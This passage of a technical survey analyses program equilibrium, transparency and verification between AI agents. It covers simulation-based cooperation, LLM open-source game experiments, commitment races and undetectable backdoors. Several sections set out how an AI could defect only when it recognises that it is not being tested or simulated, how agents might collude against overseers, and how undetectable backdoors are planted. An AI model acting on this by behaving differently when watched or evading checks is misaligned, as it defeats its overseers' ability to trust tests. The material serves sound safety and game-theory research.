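Cooperating would have given B a payoff of 2, so defecting gains nothing as long as 1 + 2ε ≤ 2, which means ε ≤ 1/2. Cooperating only some of the time gains nothing either. If B's program cooperates with probability c, SimulatingBot cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)c, and B's expected payoff is 1 + 2ε + c(1 − 2ε). When ε is below 1/2, this rises with c, so B does best by always cooperating.

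A smaller ε gives better protection against defectors but requires more computation:

| ε | Average runs when two copies meet | Constant defector's payoff | SimulatingBot's payoff against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 1.20 | 0.90 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 1.02 | 0.99 |

The method works on programs that nobody can interpret, because it only has to run them. But it assumes that a program behaves the same way in a simulation as it does for real. If B's program could detect the simulation, it would cooperate there, defect on the cluster and collect 3. The method also assumes that each side can run the other's program, which fails when one system is much larger.

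With a third player, each run of SimulatingBot has to start two more with probability 1 − ε, so for any ε below 1/2 the number of runs tends to grow instead of dying out. Simulating one randomly chosen opponent avoids this growth but loses information. Cooper and colleagues construct a game in which one player must punish whichever of the other two defects. If the punishing player simulates only player 2 and sees a defection, it can't tell whether player 2 defected first or was punishing player 3.

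Their solution gives every program the same list of random numbers. Each program uses the list to determine how many imaginary rounds have already taken place, then runs all the programs at each earlier round and uses the resulting history to identify who defected first. With a shared list, such programs can support any feasible payoffs that give every player strictly more than its minimax payoff. Without one, Cooper and colleagues prove that programs based on simulation cannot support all the payoffs in Tennenholtz's theorem. The owners of a group of agents on the cluster would therefore have to agree on a source of random numbers as well as on the programs.

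The three programs respond differently to the same opponents:

| Opponent | CliqueBot | DupocBot (large k) | SimulatingBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| Copy with a renamed variable | Defects | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| Always defects | Defects | Defects | Defects with probability 1 − ε |
| Always cooperates | Defects | Cooperates | Cooperates |

DupocBot and SimulatingBot can also cooperate with each other. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) examines this kind of cooperation. Suppose there is a short proof that SimulatingBot cooperates with DupocBot. DupocBot finds it and cooperates. SimulatingBot then cooperates too, either outright or by copying DupocBot. Once again, the existence of a proof would make its conclusion true, so Löb's theorem applies. Two owners could therefore end up cooperating without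 ever having agreed on a method.

### Mutual defection and the early tournaments

Mutual defection remains an equilibrium even when these programs are available. If B's owner submits a program that always defects, A's owner can't get more than 1 whatever it submits, so a program that always defects is a best reply. Readable programs make cooperation possible but don't guarantee it, because two owners who expect each other to defect may both do so.

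The early tournaments were not encouraging either. In 2013 an open competition gave 21 programs each other's source code for a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma. The three highest scorers ignored the code and chose at random, with the winner leaning towards defection. A single run is weak evidence when many programs choose at random, and averaging over 100 further runs changed the ranking, but conditional cooperation did no better. In the original contest, each of the new top two had defected against every opponent or against all but the three that cooperated unconditionally.

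Many entrants had tried to analyse their opponents, and some had written elaborate defences against being analysed. They had prepared for sophisticated programs but faced simple ones. Time limits caused more trouble, since a program could stall whenever another tried to run it. The failure reflects what a hobbyist could write in a few evenings more than it reflects the merits of program equilibrium, but it shows how far a theorem about ideal programs is from a working program.

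A second tournament in 2014 had eleven programs play each other repeatedly and let them simulate their opponents. Cooperation did much better than in 2013. In 963 of 1,000 repetitions, the same three programs tied for first after cooperating with each other throughout the final stage. The most successful programs simulated their opponents to find out whether they would punish defection, and cooperated if so. The tournament's design limits what the results show about program equilibrium. In the discussion of *Announcing the 2014 program equilibrium iterated PD tournament*, a commenter pointed out that the programs could run each other but not read each other, so a strategy like CliqueBot was impossible. The organiser agreed that the contest was probably not a true program game. Repetition also gave the programs a reason to cooperate that the 2013 entrants lacked.

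### Language models that write and read programs

Language models can read code that no proof search could handle, which removes some of the difficulty the 2013 entrants faced. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) began *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* by testing how well models can predict a program's behavior from its code. They took 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma from a public library and asked models whether each would cooperate for ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. They removed the comments and renamed the strategies so that models couldn't rely on telltale names. In the hardest version, they replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string.

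The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 87.6% of the time on the original code and 84.2% on the hardest version. Smaller models did much better when they could reason step by step. Mistral Small, for example, went from 40.2% to 79.7% on the original code. All these models are old by late 2026 standards, so the scores are better read as a lower bound on what current models can do.

The payoff table shows roughly how accurate a reader must be. Suppose B cooperates whenever it judges that A's program will cooperate, and misjudges with probability e in either direction. A gets 2(1 − e) by cooperating and 1 + 2e by defecting, so A does better by cooperating as long as e is below 1/4. With o4-mini's error rate of about 12% on the original code, A would get 1.75 by cooperating and 1.25 by defecting. But B's task is harder than the test o4-mini took. The library's strategies were not written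 to fool anyone, whereas an owner who wanted to exploit B would look for code that B misreads. The test also asked how a program treats an unconditional cooperator, while B needs to know how A's program will treat B.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had models write the programs. Two agents, both running the open-weight model Kimi K2, each submitted a program that played ten rounds of a game. Each agent then saw the other's code and the results, and wrote a new program. This continued for ten cycles, and the researchers repeated every pairing ten times. One game was the Prisoner's Dilemma, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The other was the Coin Game, in which two players move around a grid collecting coins, and a player loses two points when the other takes a coin of their colour.

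Each agent had one of three instructions: maximise its payoff, maximise it without deceiving or exploiting the other side, or maximise it using deception where that helps. The deceptive agents attempted exploitation most often and were almost the only ones to write code designed to mislead, but they did not do substantially better than their opponents. The cooperative agents lost only a moderate amount to both other types, because they mostly wrote defences against what they had seen in the other's code.

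These results look encouraging for conditional restraint, but the agents did not rely on program equilibrium for long. Their programs inspected the opponent's code most in the first cycle and much less afterwards. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they settled on simple variants of tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then repeats the opponent's last move, so it needs a history of play but no source code. The agents still read code between cycles, and only 9.9% of later programs showed no reaction to the opponent's previous program. But the experiment can't separate the effect of readable programs from the effect of repeated encounters.

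Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also used the average payoffs to simulate a population in which the more successful types spread. In the Coin Game, the plain payoff maximisers took over completely. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the population settled into either all cooperative or all deceptive agents, depending on its starting mix. The experiments covered two players with complete access to each other's code, and they acknowledge that models may have learned the standard strategies from their training data.

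### Strategies in plain language

Language models can interpret prose as well as code. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) replaces programs with short written strategies. One player, the dictator, either shares 60 units equally with a recipient or takes them all. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, reads both players' strategies and works out what the dictator's strategy requires. Each of the tournament's nine strategies plays dictator against every strategy, including itself, for a total of 81 decisions.

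The value of an amount v is ln(1 + v), so additional units matter less to a player that already has many. Sharing is worth 3.43 to each side, while taking is worth 4.11 to the dictator and nothing to the recipient. A dictator that shares therefore gives up 0.68 to provide 3.43, about five times as much. On the cluster, an agent that cooperates gives up 1 to provide 2, so Glass's game favors cooperation much more.

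| Strategy | Rule | Total score |
|---|---|---|
| Mirror | Share if and only if the recipient would share with this strategy | 59.06 |
| Cooperation coalition | Share with cooperative strategies, but not with those that share unconditionally | 59.01 |
| Chivalry | Treat the recipient as it would treat an unconditional sharer | 57.65 |
| Conditional cooperator | Share with strategies that show norms of reciprocity | 56.30 |
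| Generous | Always share | 48.08 |
| Selfish | Always take | 40.43 |

The three strategies missing from the table are also conditional, and they scored between Conditional cooperator and Generous. Selfish came last because every strategy except Generous took from it. When two other models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, repeated the judgements, their answers matched the original ones in 97.5% and 96.3% of cases. A plain-language strategy is thus much less brittle than CliqueBot, since rewording it rarely changes how a model reads it.

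When Mirror meets Mirror, the rules allow either both to share or both to take. DupocBot's version of this puzzle has a mathematical answer, but Glass notes that here the judging model simply chose sharing, on the grounds that reciprocity is cooperative in spirit. A different judge could choose otherwise, so the parties would be relying on the judge's disposition as well as on each other's strategies.

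Universal taking is a Nash equilibrium in this tournament too, because no strategy does better than taking when everyone else takes. Glass argues that an author who thinks any of the nine strategies might turn up should still never submit Selfish, because Cooperation coalition does at least as well against every strategy in the pool and better against some. The argument is sound for this pool, but it depends on which strategies are in it. Seven of the nine were conditional, and only one always took.

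Glass's most useful finding for verified mutual restraint is that two strategies can conflict even though both favour cooperation. Cooperation coalition takes from unconditional sharers because their generosity supports exploiters. Chivalry defends unconditional sharers by taking from anyone who would take from them. When the two meet, each counts as a violator under the other's rule, so both take. With Glass's payoffs, the pair loses about 40% of the value it could have had. Yet in his model of a population under strong selection, welfare differs by only 0.3% between a world dominated by one norm and a world dominated by the other. Two agents can therefore agree about how to treat each other, read each other's rules correctly, and still fail to cooperate because they disagree about how to treat a third party.

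The tournament also carries out each strategy exactly as written. Real agents can publish one rule and follow another, and the models in Shi and colleagues' experiments often did not do what they had announced. Glass's results apply only where something binds the agent to its published strategy.

### Threats and races to commit first

A program can also use conditional cooperation to enforce an unfair demand. Take the unequal bargain in which A gets 1.2 and B gets 2.4. Suppose B's owner publishes this program before A's owner has chosen: "If A's program always cooperates, cooperate with probability 0.6. Otherwise, defect." A gets 1.2 by accepting and at most 1 by refusing, so a self-interested A accepts. B's program has the same structure as a fair conditional commitment and differs only in how much B demands.

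Leskelä observes that the target of a threat has little reason to help make it credible. This offers less protection once A and B have opened their programs to make cooperation possible, because each can then read the other's threats too. A could refuse to read B's program, but it would also give up the benefits of program equilibrium.

If publishing first brings an advantage, both owners have a reason to hurry. Suppose both publish the demand for 2.4 before seeing the other's program. Each program requires certain cooperation but offers only a 60% chance of cooperating in return, so both agents defect. They get 1 each, although a program for equal cooperation would have given them 2 each. Daniel Kokotajlo called this the commitment races problem in a 2019 essay. Each party has a reason to commit before learning about the other or thinking carefully, because if it waits, its opponent may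 commit first and leave it only bad options.

The damage is greater when a clash destroys something. Suppose a spare block of processors becomes available and both agents want it. Each can insist on having it or be willing to yield. If both are willing to yield, they divide it. If both insist, their jobs crash. The payoffs for this game differ from the standard ones:

| | B yields | B insists |
|---|---|---|
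| **A yields** | 2, 2 | 1, 3 |
| **A insists** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |

If A's program visibly insists whatever B does, B's best reply is to yield and take 1. The program works as a threat because it does not respond to B. If both owners submit such a program, both jobs crash, and reading each other's code comes too late to help.

### Safe Pareto improvements and renegotiation

Oesterheld and Conitzer proposed a partial remedy, the safe Pareto improvement. A Pareto improvement makes at least one party better off and none worse off. A safe one guarantees that no party will be worse off, however the agents would have played the original game, so the owners can accept it without agreeing on who would have won.

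For the spare block, the owners could have the cluster slow both jobs down instead of letting them crash, which might be worth 1 to each owner. They would also instruct their agents to bargain exactly as if a clash still left each owner with 0. Neither owner can lose by this change, because the result is the same as before if one agent would have yielded, and each owner gets 1 instead of 0 if both would have insisted.

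The scheme depends on the agents following the instruction to bargain as before. If they respond to the milder consequence instead, insisting becomes safer. A gets 3 by insisting and 2 by yielding if B yields, and now gets 1 either way if B insists. Both agents may therefore insist every time and get 1 each, whereas fear of a crash might have led them to divide the block and get 2 each. Each owner would need to verify that the other's agent was ignoring the new payoffs, which is harder than checking which action it took.

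In program games, the parties can build the improvement into their programs. In 2024, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé studied programs with a renegotiation clause. Such a program has a default strategy and computes what would happen if both programs followed their defaults. If the result is wasteful, the program searches for an alternative that is better for both and that the other program's clause also accepts. It plays that alternative if it finds one and its default otherwise, so an owner can add the clause without abandoning its original demand.

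They showed that, under certain assumptions about what the players believe, each player prefers to include such a clause. Each will also agree to renegotiate at least to the point where both get their lowest payoff among the efficient outcomes. An outcome is efficient if no change could make one player better off without making the other worse off. For the spare block, the efficient outcomes pay (3, 1), (2, 2) and (1, 3), so each player is guaranteed at least 1.

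A has a strategic reason not to promise more. If A's clause gave B 2 after a clash, B could get 2 by insisting when A also insists, but only 1 by yielding, so A's insistence would no longer put any pressure on B. A promise of 1 avoids this because B gets the same by yielding. The guarantee therefore removes the worst result of a clash but leaves most of the dispute about the division unresolved.

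On the original cluster the guarantee is worth nothing, because the outcome in which A cooperates and B defects is efficient and gives A 0. It is efficient because any change that helps A hurts B. Two programs stuck at mutual defection could still renegotiate to 2 each if both clauses specified that result, but the theorem doesn't ensure that they will. If each program's clause accepts only results that favour that program, the race to make demands continues in the clauses.

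Renegotiation also requires both programs to have a clause for it and to be able to read each other's. An agent that committed to an unconditional demand before anyone thought of adding such a clause gains nothing from its opponent's willingness to renegotiate. The clause also doesn't help an agent that gives in to a threat. If B insists and A yields, the outcome is already efficient, so A's payoff stays at 1.

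## How much one system must see of another

Program equilibrium assumes that each program can read all of the other's code, which the owners of agents A and B would rarely allow. More often, B's owner would know only a few facts about A, such as who developed it or how it behaved in some tests. This partial transparency can still support conditional restraint, as long as A cannot become less cooperative without changing what B can see.

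### Partly visible dispositions

Gauthier (1986), in *Morals by agreement*, considered people whose dispositions are translucent, meaning that others can read them, but not perfectly. He asked whether such a person does better by cooperating with those who seem likely to do the same or by always taking the larger payoff. According to the summary in McClennen (2009), *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice*, Gauthier concluded that under certain conditions it is rational to be disposed to follow a fair cooperative scheme, even where another action would have a larger payoff. Gauthier's people are only an analogy for AI systems, but his condition for when conditional cooperation does better involves only payoffs and probabilities, so it applies to AI systems too.

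Suppose agents from a large population meet in pairs, and each agent is either a conditional cooperator or a defector. Three numbers describe the situation:

- p is the probability that two conditional cooperators recognise each other and cooperate.
- q is the probability that a conditional cooperator fails to recognise a defector, which then exploits it.
- r is the share of conditional cooperators in the population.

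In all other cases both agents defect. Dividing the standard payoffs by 3 makes them run from 0 to 1, with T = 1, R = 2/3, P = 1/3 and S = 0. A conditional cooperator gains 1/3 over mutual defection when it finds a partner and loses 1/3 when a defector exploits it, so it expects

1/3 + rp/3 − (1 − r)q/3.

A defector gains 2/3 over mutual defection whenever it exploits a conditional cooperator, so it expects

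1/3 + 2rq/3.

The conditional cooperator does better if rp − (1 − r)q > 2rq, which simplifies to

p/q > (1 + r)/r.

If half the population cooperates conditionally, r is 1/2 and p must exceed three times q. The requirement is much stricter when conditional cooperators are rare:

| Share of conditional cooperators (r) | p must be greater than | Highest q that p = 1 can offset |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly 1 | 2q | 50% |
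| 0.5 | 3q | 33% |
| 0.1 | 11q | 9% |
| 0.01 | 101q | 1% |

The first systems to adopt conditional restraint therefore need much better recognition than those that join later.

Gauthier's calculation leaves out the case where one conditional cooperator trusts another that does not trust it in return. Franssen's *Constrained maximization reconsidered* extends the model to cover this accidental exploitation. With the standard payoffs, cooperating always lowers an agent's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 2. Let s be the probability that a conditional cooperator trusts one of its own kind, and w the probability that it trusts a defector. On the original scale, it expects 1 + s from its own kind and 1 − w from a defector, while a defector expects 1 + 2w from it. Conditional cooperators then do better than defectors if s/w > (1 + r)/r. The required ratio is the same as before, but it now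 applies to how well each agent reads the other, so two conditional cooperators need not recognise each other at the same time.

Franssen objects mainly that the argument takes r as given, so it applies only to a single actor who joins a population of simple rule-followers. If the owners of A and B choose dispositions at the same time, neither can treat r as fixed. Two conditional cooperators are in equilibrium if p is at least 2q, but two defectors are also in equilibrium, since an agent that switched alone would get 1 − q instead of 1. Each owner also has to know how well the other's agent reads dispositions, or it cannot tell which case it is in.

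Parfit (2001) points out that agents who cannot hide their dispositions may benefit from being truly disposed to carry out their threats and to ignore the threats of others, as well as from being disposed to cooperate. The program that visibly insists on the spare block is an example.

### Changes that the other side cannot see

Gauthier treats q as a fixed error rate, but a defector has an incentive to look trustworthy. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) gives a model in which this incentive matters. Each program receives a belief about its opponent instead of the opponent's code. The belief assigns a probability to each program the other owner might have submitted. A transparency map determines which belief B's program receives for each program A's owner could submit. If the belief always identifies A's program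 with certainty, the model is the ordinary program game. If B's program receives the same belief whatever A's owner submits, choosing a program amounts to choosing an action in the original game.

Between these extremes, the important question is whether A's owner can change what A does without changing the belief that B's program receives. A player has undetectable deviations if, for every program it might submit, every belief that program might receive and every action x, some program exists that

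1. gives the opponent the same belief as the original program, and
2. plays x when it receives the belief in question.

Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players have undetectable deviations, the program game has the same pure equilibrium outcomes (those in which nobody chooses at random) as the original game. On the cluster, the only such outcome is mutual defection.

To prove this, suppose the programs of players A and B cooperate in equilibrium. A could replace its program with one that looks the same to B's program but defects. B's program would receive the same belief and still cooperate, so A would get 3 instead of 2, and the original pair was not an equilibrium. More generally, each player's action in an equilibrium must be a best reply to the other's, because otherwise the player could switch to an identical-looking program that plays something better. The actions therefore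 form a Nash equilibrium of the original game. Conversely, any pure Nash equilibrium of the original game remains possible, because two programs that ignore their beliefs and always play those actions are in equilibrium.

By the same argument, cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma fails if even one side can deviate undetected. If only A can do so, A must be playing its best reply, which is to defect. B would then get 0 by cooperating, but can secure at least 1 with a program that always defects. So B defects too, even though A can see everything B does, and the one-way check helps neither side.

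Gauthier's condition leads to the same result. A perfect twin earns trust as often as the program it imitates, so w equals s and s cannot be three times w.

The theorem doesn't promise cooperation when deviations are visible. It also says nothing about equilibria in which owners pick their programs at random.

### Tests that a system can recognise

Black-box testing is a common form of partial transparency. B's owner runs A on a set of trial inputs and observes only its behavior. Duclaux and colleagues note that A can deviate undetectably on every input outside the trial set. Tests can deter A only if A cannot tell trials from real use. Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for a system's ability to notice that it is being tested.

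The standard payoffs show how good A's judgement has to be. Suppose B's owner tests A once and lets B cooperate only if A cooperates in the test. A defects whenever it thinks the situation is real. It recognises real use with probability h, and mistakes the test for real use with probability e. B's cooperation is worth 2 to A, and A's own defection is worth 1, so A expects

2(1 − e) + h.

Always cooperating would give it 2, so the deception earns more if h is greater than 2e. If A can't tell the difference at all, h equals e and the deception produces a loss after a single test.

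More tests make the deception harder as long as A sometimes mistakes a test for real use. If A must pass all n independent tests, its expected payoff is 2(1 − e)ⁿ + h. If A recognises real use 90% of the time, deception remains worthwhile when it mistakes up to 45% of tests for real use with one test, but only up to about 3% with 20. If A never makes this mistake, no number of tests will deter it. B's owner would therefore gain more from making one test realistic than from adding any number of tests that A always recognises.

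### Simulated programs at different levels of transparency

Duclaux and colleagues also measured how much transparency is needed for cooperation among a fixed set of eight programs. Two never change their action. Four run their opponent against test programs and base their choice on the result. The other two, DupocBot and CUPOD, search for proofs. The researchers used computer-checked proofs to establish how the programs play each other, and confirmed Critch and colleagues' suspicion that DupocBot defects against CUPOD while CUPOD cooperates. The payoffs were T = 3, R = 2, P = 0 and S = −1.

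The researchers then made each program uncertain about which opponent it faced. Its belief gave the most probability to the actual opponent and less to programs that were less similar to that opponent. Similarity meant acting alike against the same opponents in one series and having similar code in the other. Each program cooperated if its belief gave a total probability of at least α to opponents with which it would cooperate. A program with a higher α, which the researchers call caution, needs stronger evidence to cooperate.

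The researchers defined the transparency level t as the fraction of the initial uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the signal removes. With eight equally likely programs, the initial uncertainty is 3 bits, or three yes-or-no questions, so a level of 0.48 removes about 1.4 bits. They computed every equilibrium for 101 levels of transparency and nine levels of caution. They also simulated populations in which programs with above-average payoffs became more common.

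At a caution level of 0.8 and with similarity based on behaviour, mutual defection was the only equilibrium outcome at t = 0.47. At t = 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared and every simulated population reached it. The other caution levels had similar thresholds:

| Caution (α) | Lowest t with full cooperation, similar behaviour | Lowest t with full cooperation, similar code |
|---|---|---|
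| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Below the thresholds, populations settled on mutual defection, except in a few narrow ranges where they kept cycling and cooperated about 20% of the time. Mutual defection was an equilibrium at every level of transparency, but no simulated population ended there once full cooperation was possible.

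The programs failed to cooperate at low transparency because they ignored small differences in belief and reacted only when the total probability passed α, not because deviations were undetectable. At any transparency above zero, each of the eight programs produced a slightly different belief, so a switch always left some trace. Less caution made cooperation possible at lower transparency, but Duclaux and colleagues note that DupocBot loses its protection against exploitation once it acts on a belief, because the real opponent may not be one of the programs it has proved to be cooperative.

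With full transparency, all 1,000 simulated populations became fully cooperative. In 955 of them, DupocBot survived alongside unconditional cooperators and a third program, which cooperates with any program that cooperates with an unconditional cooperator. These three types all cooperate with one another, so they earn the same. But DupocBot is still necessary, because defectors could easily exploit a population made up only of unconditional cooperators. In every fully cooperative equilibrium, each owner chose DupocBot with probability at least 1/9.

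These numbers are for a set of eight small programs. When the researchers added two programs, each designed to defect against one particular opponent, the share of populations that reached full cooperation at full transparency fell to 97.5%. The outcomes of two of the original pairings also depend on an unsolved problem about the length of certain proofs, and the results above assume one answer. Under the other answer, 95.9% of populations still reach full cooperation at full transparency, but there are no longer single thresholds. At the higher caution levels, as transparency rises, cooperation becomes possible at some low levels, then impossible, then possible again.

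Duclaux and colleagues leave open whether more transparency helps in general, since it also changes what each program does. They expect a similar effect in large language models but have not tested any. Their signals were honest, always giving the true program the highest probability, but an owner who wanted to exploit B would try to write a program for which that was false. The researchers are interested in preventing cooperation, since agents that can read each other may collude against the people overseeing them.

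### Cooperation between similar systems

B may need much less information than a list of candidates. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, each program sees only a number that measures how differently the two programs make the decision. A third party could supply the number, or the programs might learn that they come from the same code base.

In the simplest version, each owner submits a threshold, and its program cooperates if the number it sees is no higher than that threshold. The number is the gap between the two thresholds plus a random error between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each program. If both owners submit 1, the gap is 0, so both programs always cooperate.

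Suppose A's owner lowers its threshold to 0.8, which creates a gap of 0.2. A now cooperates only if its error is at most 0.6, which is 60% of the time. B still has a threshold of 1, so it cooperates if its error is at most 0.8, which is 80% of the time. A saves 0.4 by cooperating less and loses 2 × 0.2 = 0.4 because B does too, so with the standard payoffs A's total is unchanged. If B's cooperation were worth 3 to A instead of 2, A would lose 0.2 overall.

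The arrangement works because the threshold being measured also determines A's conduct. If the number showed only whether the agents had the same developer, A's owner could lower the threshold without being detected, and the undetectable-deviation theorem would apply.

The researchers prove that a suitable measure of similarity can support any outcome that gives each player at least its minimax payoff, and that this measure can have just two values. A single yes-or-no signal can therefore support the same outcomes as access to the other program's complete code, if it answers the right question. The thresholds in Duclaux and colleagues' experiments also depended on the kind of information. At a caution level of 0.5, cooperation based on code similarity needed half as much transparency as cooperation based on behavioural similarity, but at 0.9 code similarity needed more.

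Similarity can also rule out lopsided bargains such as the one that pays A 1.2 and B 2.4. In a symmetric game like the one on the cluster, the best equilibrium pays both players equally if the similarity measure treats the players alike, rates exact copies as most similar and reveals little about programs that are very different. If the payoffs were unequal, the player with the lower payoff could do better by submitting a copy of the other's program.

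Learning to cooperate this way is harder. The researchers trained pairs of neural networks on a more complex Prisoner's Dilemma, in which mutual cooperation paid −1 and mutual defection −5. Networks that only learned to respond to each other generally ended in mutual defection, and none of the 26 runs found a cooperative equilibrium. In another 28 runs, the researchers first trained each network to do well against copies of itself and against random networks. Of these, 26 reached a partly cooperative equilibrium. The average payoff over all 28 was about −2.77, a little more than halfway from mutual defection to full cooperation. The networks had cooperated almost completely before they began training against each other, but cooperated less afterward. Random networks are also a poor substitute for an opponent that has learned to exploit.

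*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), a paper on similarity signals between language models, defines a stable choice differently. Each agent assumes that if it changes its action, the other will make the same change with some probability b. If A and B are both cooperating and A considers defecting, it expects b + 3(1 − b) = 3 − 2b. When b is at least 1/2, this is no more than the 2 it gets by continuing to cooperate, so mutual cooperation is stable. When b is above 1/2, mutual defection is not stable, because switching to cooperation is worth 2b, which is more than the 1 from continuing to defect. The paper also constructs a symmetric two-player game that has no such stable choice for any b strictly between 0 and 1. A also needs good evidence for b, because if B has only claimed to be similar and always defects, A gets 0 by cooperating.

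### What an inspection gives away

An inspection can also reveal something the other side can exploit. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) illustrates this with two countries on the brink of war, as an analogy for AI systems. One country could get better terms by letting inspectors confirm that its army is strong, but the inspectors would also find its weak point. It may therefore refuse, and the countries fight a war that both would have preferred to avoid.

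The same thing could happen on the cluster. Suppose B can offer A part of a spare block of processors worth 4. If A declines, B gets nothing, and A gets 2 if it has another supplier or 0 if it doesn't. B thinks there is a 1 in 4 chance that A has one. An offer of 2 would always succeed and leave B with 2. An offer of almost nothing succeeds only if A has no other supplier, but it is worth about 3/4 × 4 = 3 to B on average, so B makes the low offer. If A does have another supplier, it declines and the block stands idle.

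A could open its records to prove that it has a supplier, and the two could agree on 2.5 for A and 1.5 for B. But the records would also show which of A's two accounts is unprotected. By raiding that account, B would gain 1 and A would lose 1. Without the records B has to guess, and since a wrong guess costs it 2, it leaves both accounts alone. Once B has seen the records, it can raid the right account whatever it has promised. The payoffs when A does have a supplier are:

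| | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps its records closed | 2 | 0 |
| A opens them, and B raids the account | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| A opens them only to a B that is bound not to raid | 2.5 | 1.5 |

A will not open its records unconditionally, because 1.5 is less than 2. With conditional disclosure, A's program first reads B's program and opens the records only if B's program will pay 2.5 for proof of a supplier and leave the accounts alone. Both sides then gain, and B's average payoff over both kinds of A rises from 3 to 1/4 × 1.5 + 3/4 × 4 = 3.375.

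More generally, DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that players who can make conditional commitments and conditional disclosures can reach any feasible payoffs that give each player at least what it could expect if the others punished it while withholding their private information. Earlier theory, which allowed commitments but not disclosure, covered only agreements under which no player would gain by lying about its private information. They can drop this restriction because they assume that disclosures are always genuine, so a player can withhold private information but cannot falsify it.

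If A and B each wait for the other to disclose first, neither will. DiGiovanni and Clifton solve this by extending SimulatingBot, so that with a small probability ε a program discloses or cooperates without completing its checks. The programs use shared random numbers to do this together. This leaves a little room for exploitation. An owner who submits a different program can gain at most

u × (1/(1 − ε)² − 1),

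where u is the largest payoff in the game. If u is 5 and ε is 0.01, the limit is about 0.1. To stop a program from cooperating only when it is simulated, the design also hides from it how deep it is in the chain of simulations.

B may learn A's secret as soon as it reads A's program, before any condition applies. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest keeping the code for A's strategy separate from its private information, so that A can show the code without revealing the information. Alternatively, copies of both agents could read each other's full code inside a sealed environment and report only what the two programs decide to do and disclose. If a copy tried to pass on anything else, the environment would delete everything inside it.

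DiGiovanni and Clifton describe their scheme as an ideal that no current AI system or human institution can meet. They also doubt that networks trained by different developers could understand each other's commitments unless the developers had coordinated beforehand.

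## Technical means of checking another AI system

DiGiovanni and Clifton's scheme assumes that each agent can learn what the other has committed to do. The methods available in 2026 establish narrower facts, such as which software a machine loaded or which model wrote a reply. No single method establishes whether B will stay inside its own block of processors, which is what A's owner wants to know.

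| Method | What a successful check establishes | What it leaves open | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof about code | A program always obeys a stated rule | What a neural network will decide | Practical for small programs |
| Behavioural test | B behaved acceptably on the inputs tried | Rare inputs, and tests that B recognises | In wide use |
| Interpretability | B's internal activity contains no known warning sign | Signs that nobody has learned to read | Research |
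| Hardware attestation | One machine loaded approved software | The model's conduct, other machines, later changes | Hardware on sale, standards incomplete |
| Proof of inference | A stated model produced a given output | Whether the output is harmless, and whether B acted on it | Prototypes |
| Recomputation | The same, with some probability of error | The same | Works for models whose outputs repeat |
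| Tamper-evident log | Nobody has changed a record since its creation | Events that nobody recorded | Standard components |
| Auditable reasons | Selected claims match the facts | Claims that nobody can look up | Early experiments |

### Proofs about code

A formal proof can show from a program's text that the program obeys a precise rule, such as "this program never starts a job outside block A". A proof assistant, which is software that checks every step of a mathematical argument, can confirm that the rule holds for all possible inputs. Most of the effort is in writing the rule and the proof, which takes expertise. The method suits schedulers, gates and other short programs.

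A formal proof covers only the version of a system that someone has formalised. FlashProve, a prototype that Anthropic released in November 2026, proves which model produced a reply. Its developers used the proof assistant Lean to prove the protocol secure and to write a slow verifier. For everyday use they added a faster verifier in C++, which agreed with the slow one on every test but has no proof of its own. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), the team does not promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all match.

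The behavior of an agent built on a language model depends mostly on the model's weights, which no programmer wrote. Proving that B will never take A's processors would require two things that nobody has for a large language model: a mathematical definition of taking them that covers every message B might read, and a way to reason through billions of weights.

### Backdoors that no feasible inspection can find

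For some networks, inspection can fail even when the inspector sees everything. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a loan-approval model. The bank can measure the model's accuracy on applications it has held back, but the company may have planted a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that lets anyone with a secret key get an application approved by altering a few details.

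They prove two results, which differ in what the bank can see.

- If the bank can only run the model, the company can plant a backdoor in any model at all. The mechanism responds only to inputs that carry a valid digital signature, which nobody can feasibly produce without the key. Even someone who could run both the clean and the altered model could not find a single input on which they differ.
- If the bank also sees the weights and the training data, the company can still hide a backdoor in two simple kinds of network. It follows the agreed training procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers that the procedure uses. No efficient program can then tell the altered network from an honest one.

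Both results assume that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any practical computer, as most modern cryptography does. The second result is more alarming, but neither kind of network resembles a modern language model. A follow-up, *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024), says that such backdoors probably cannot be added to every training procedure. It constructs them for networks whose makers have scrambled the network's description without changing its behaviour, and outlines how the idea could extend to language models. A's owner could avoid that particular danger by refusing to deal with scrambled models.

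These results concern deliberate sabotage, so they don't show that ordinary training produces undetectable dispositions. Sabotage is still a realistic concern for A and B, because B's owner may have trained B's model. B could pass every inspection and take A's processors only after receiving a particular message. An undetectable deviation like this rules out cooperation in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma.

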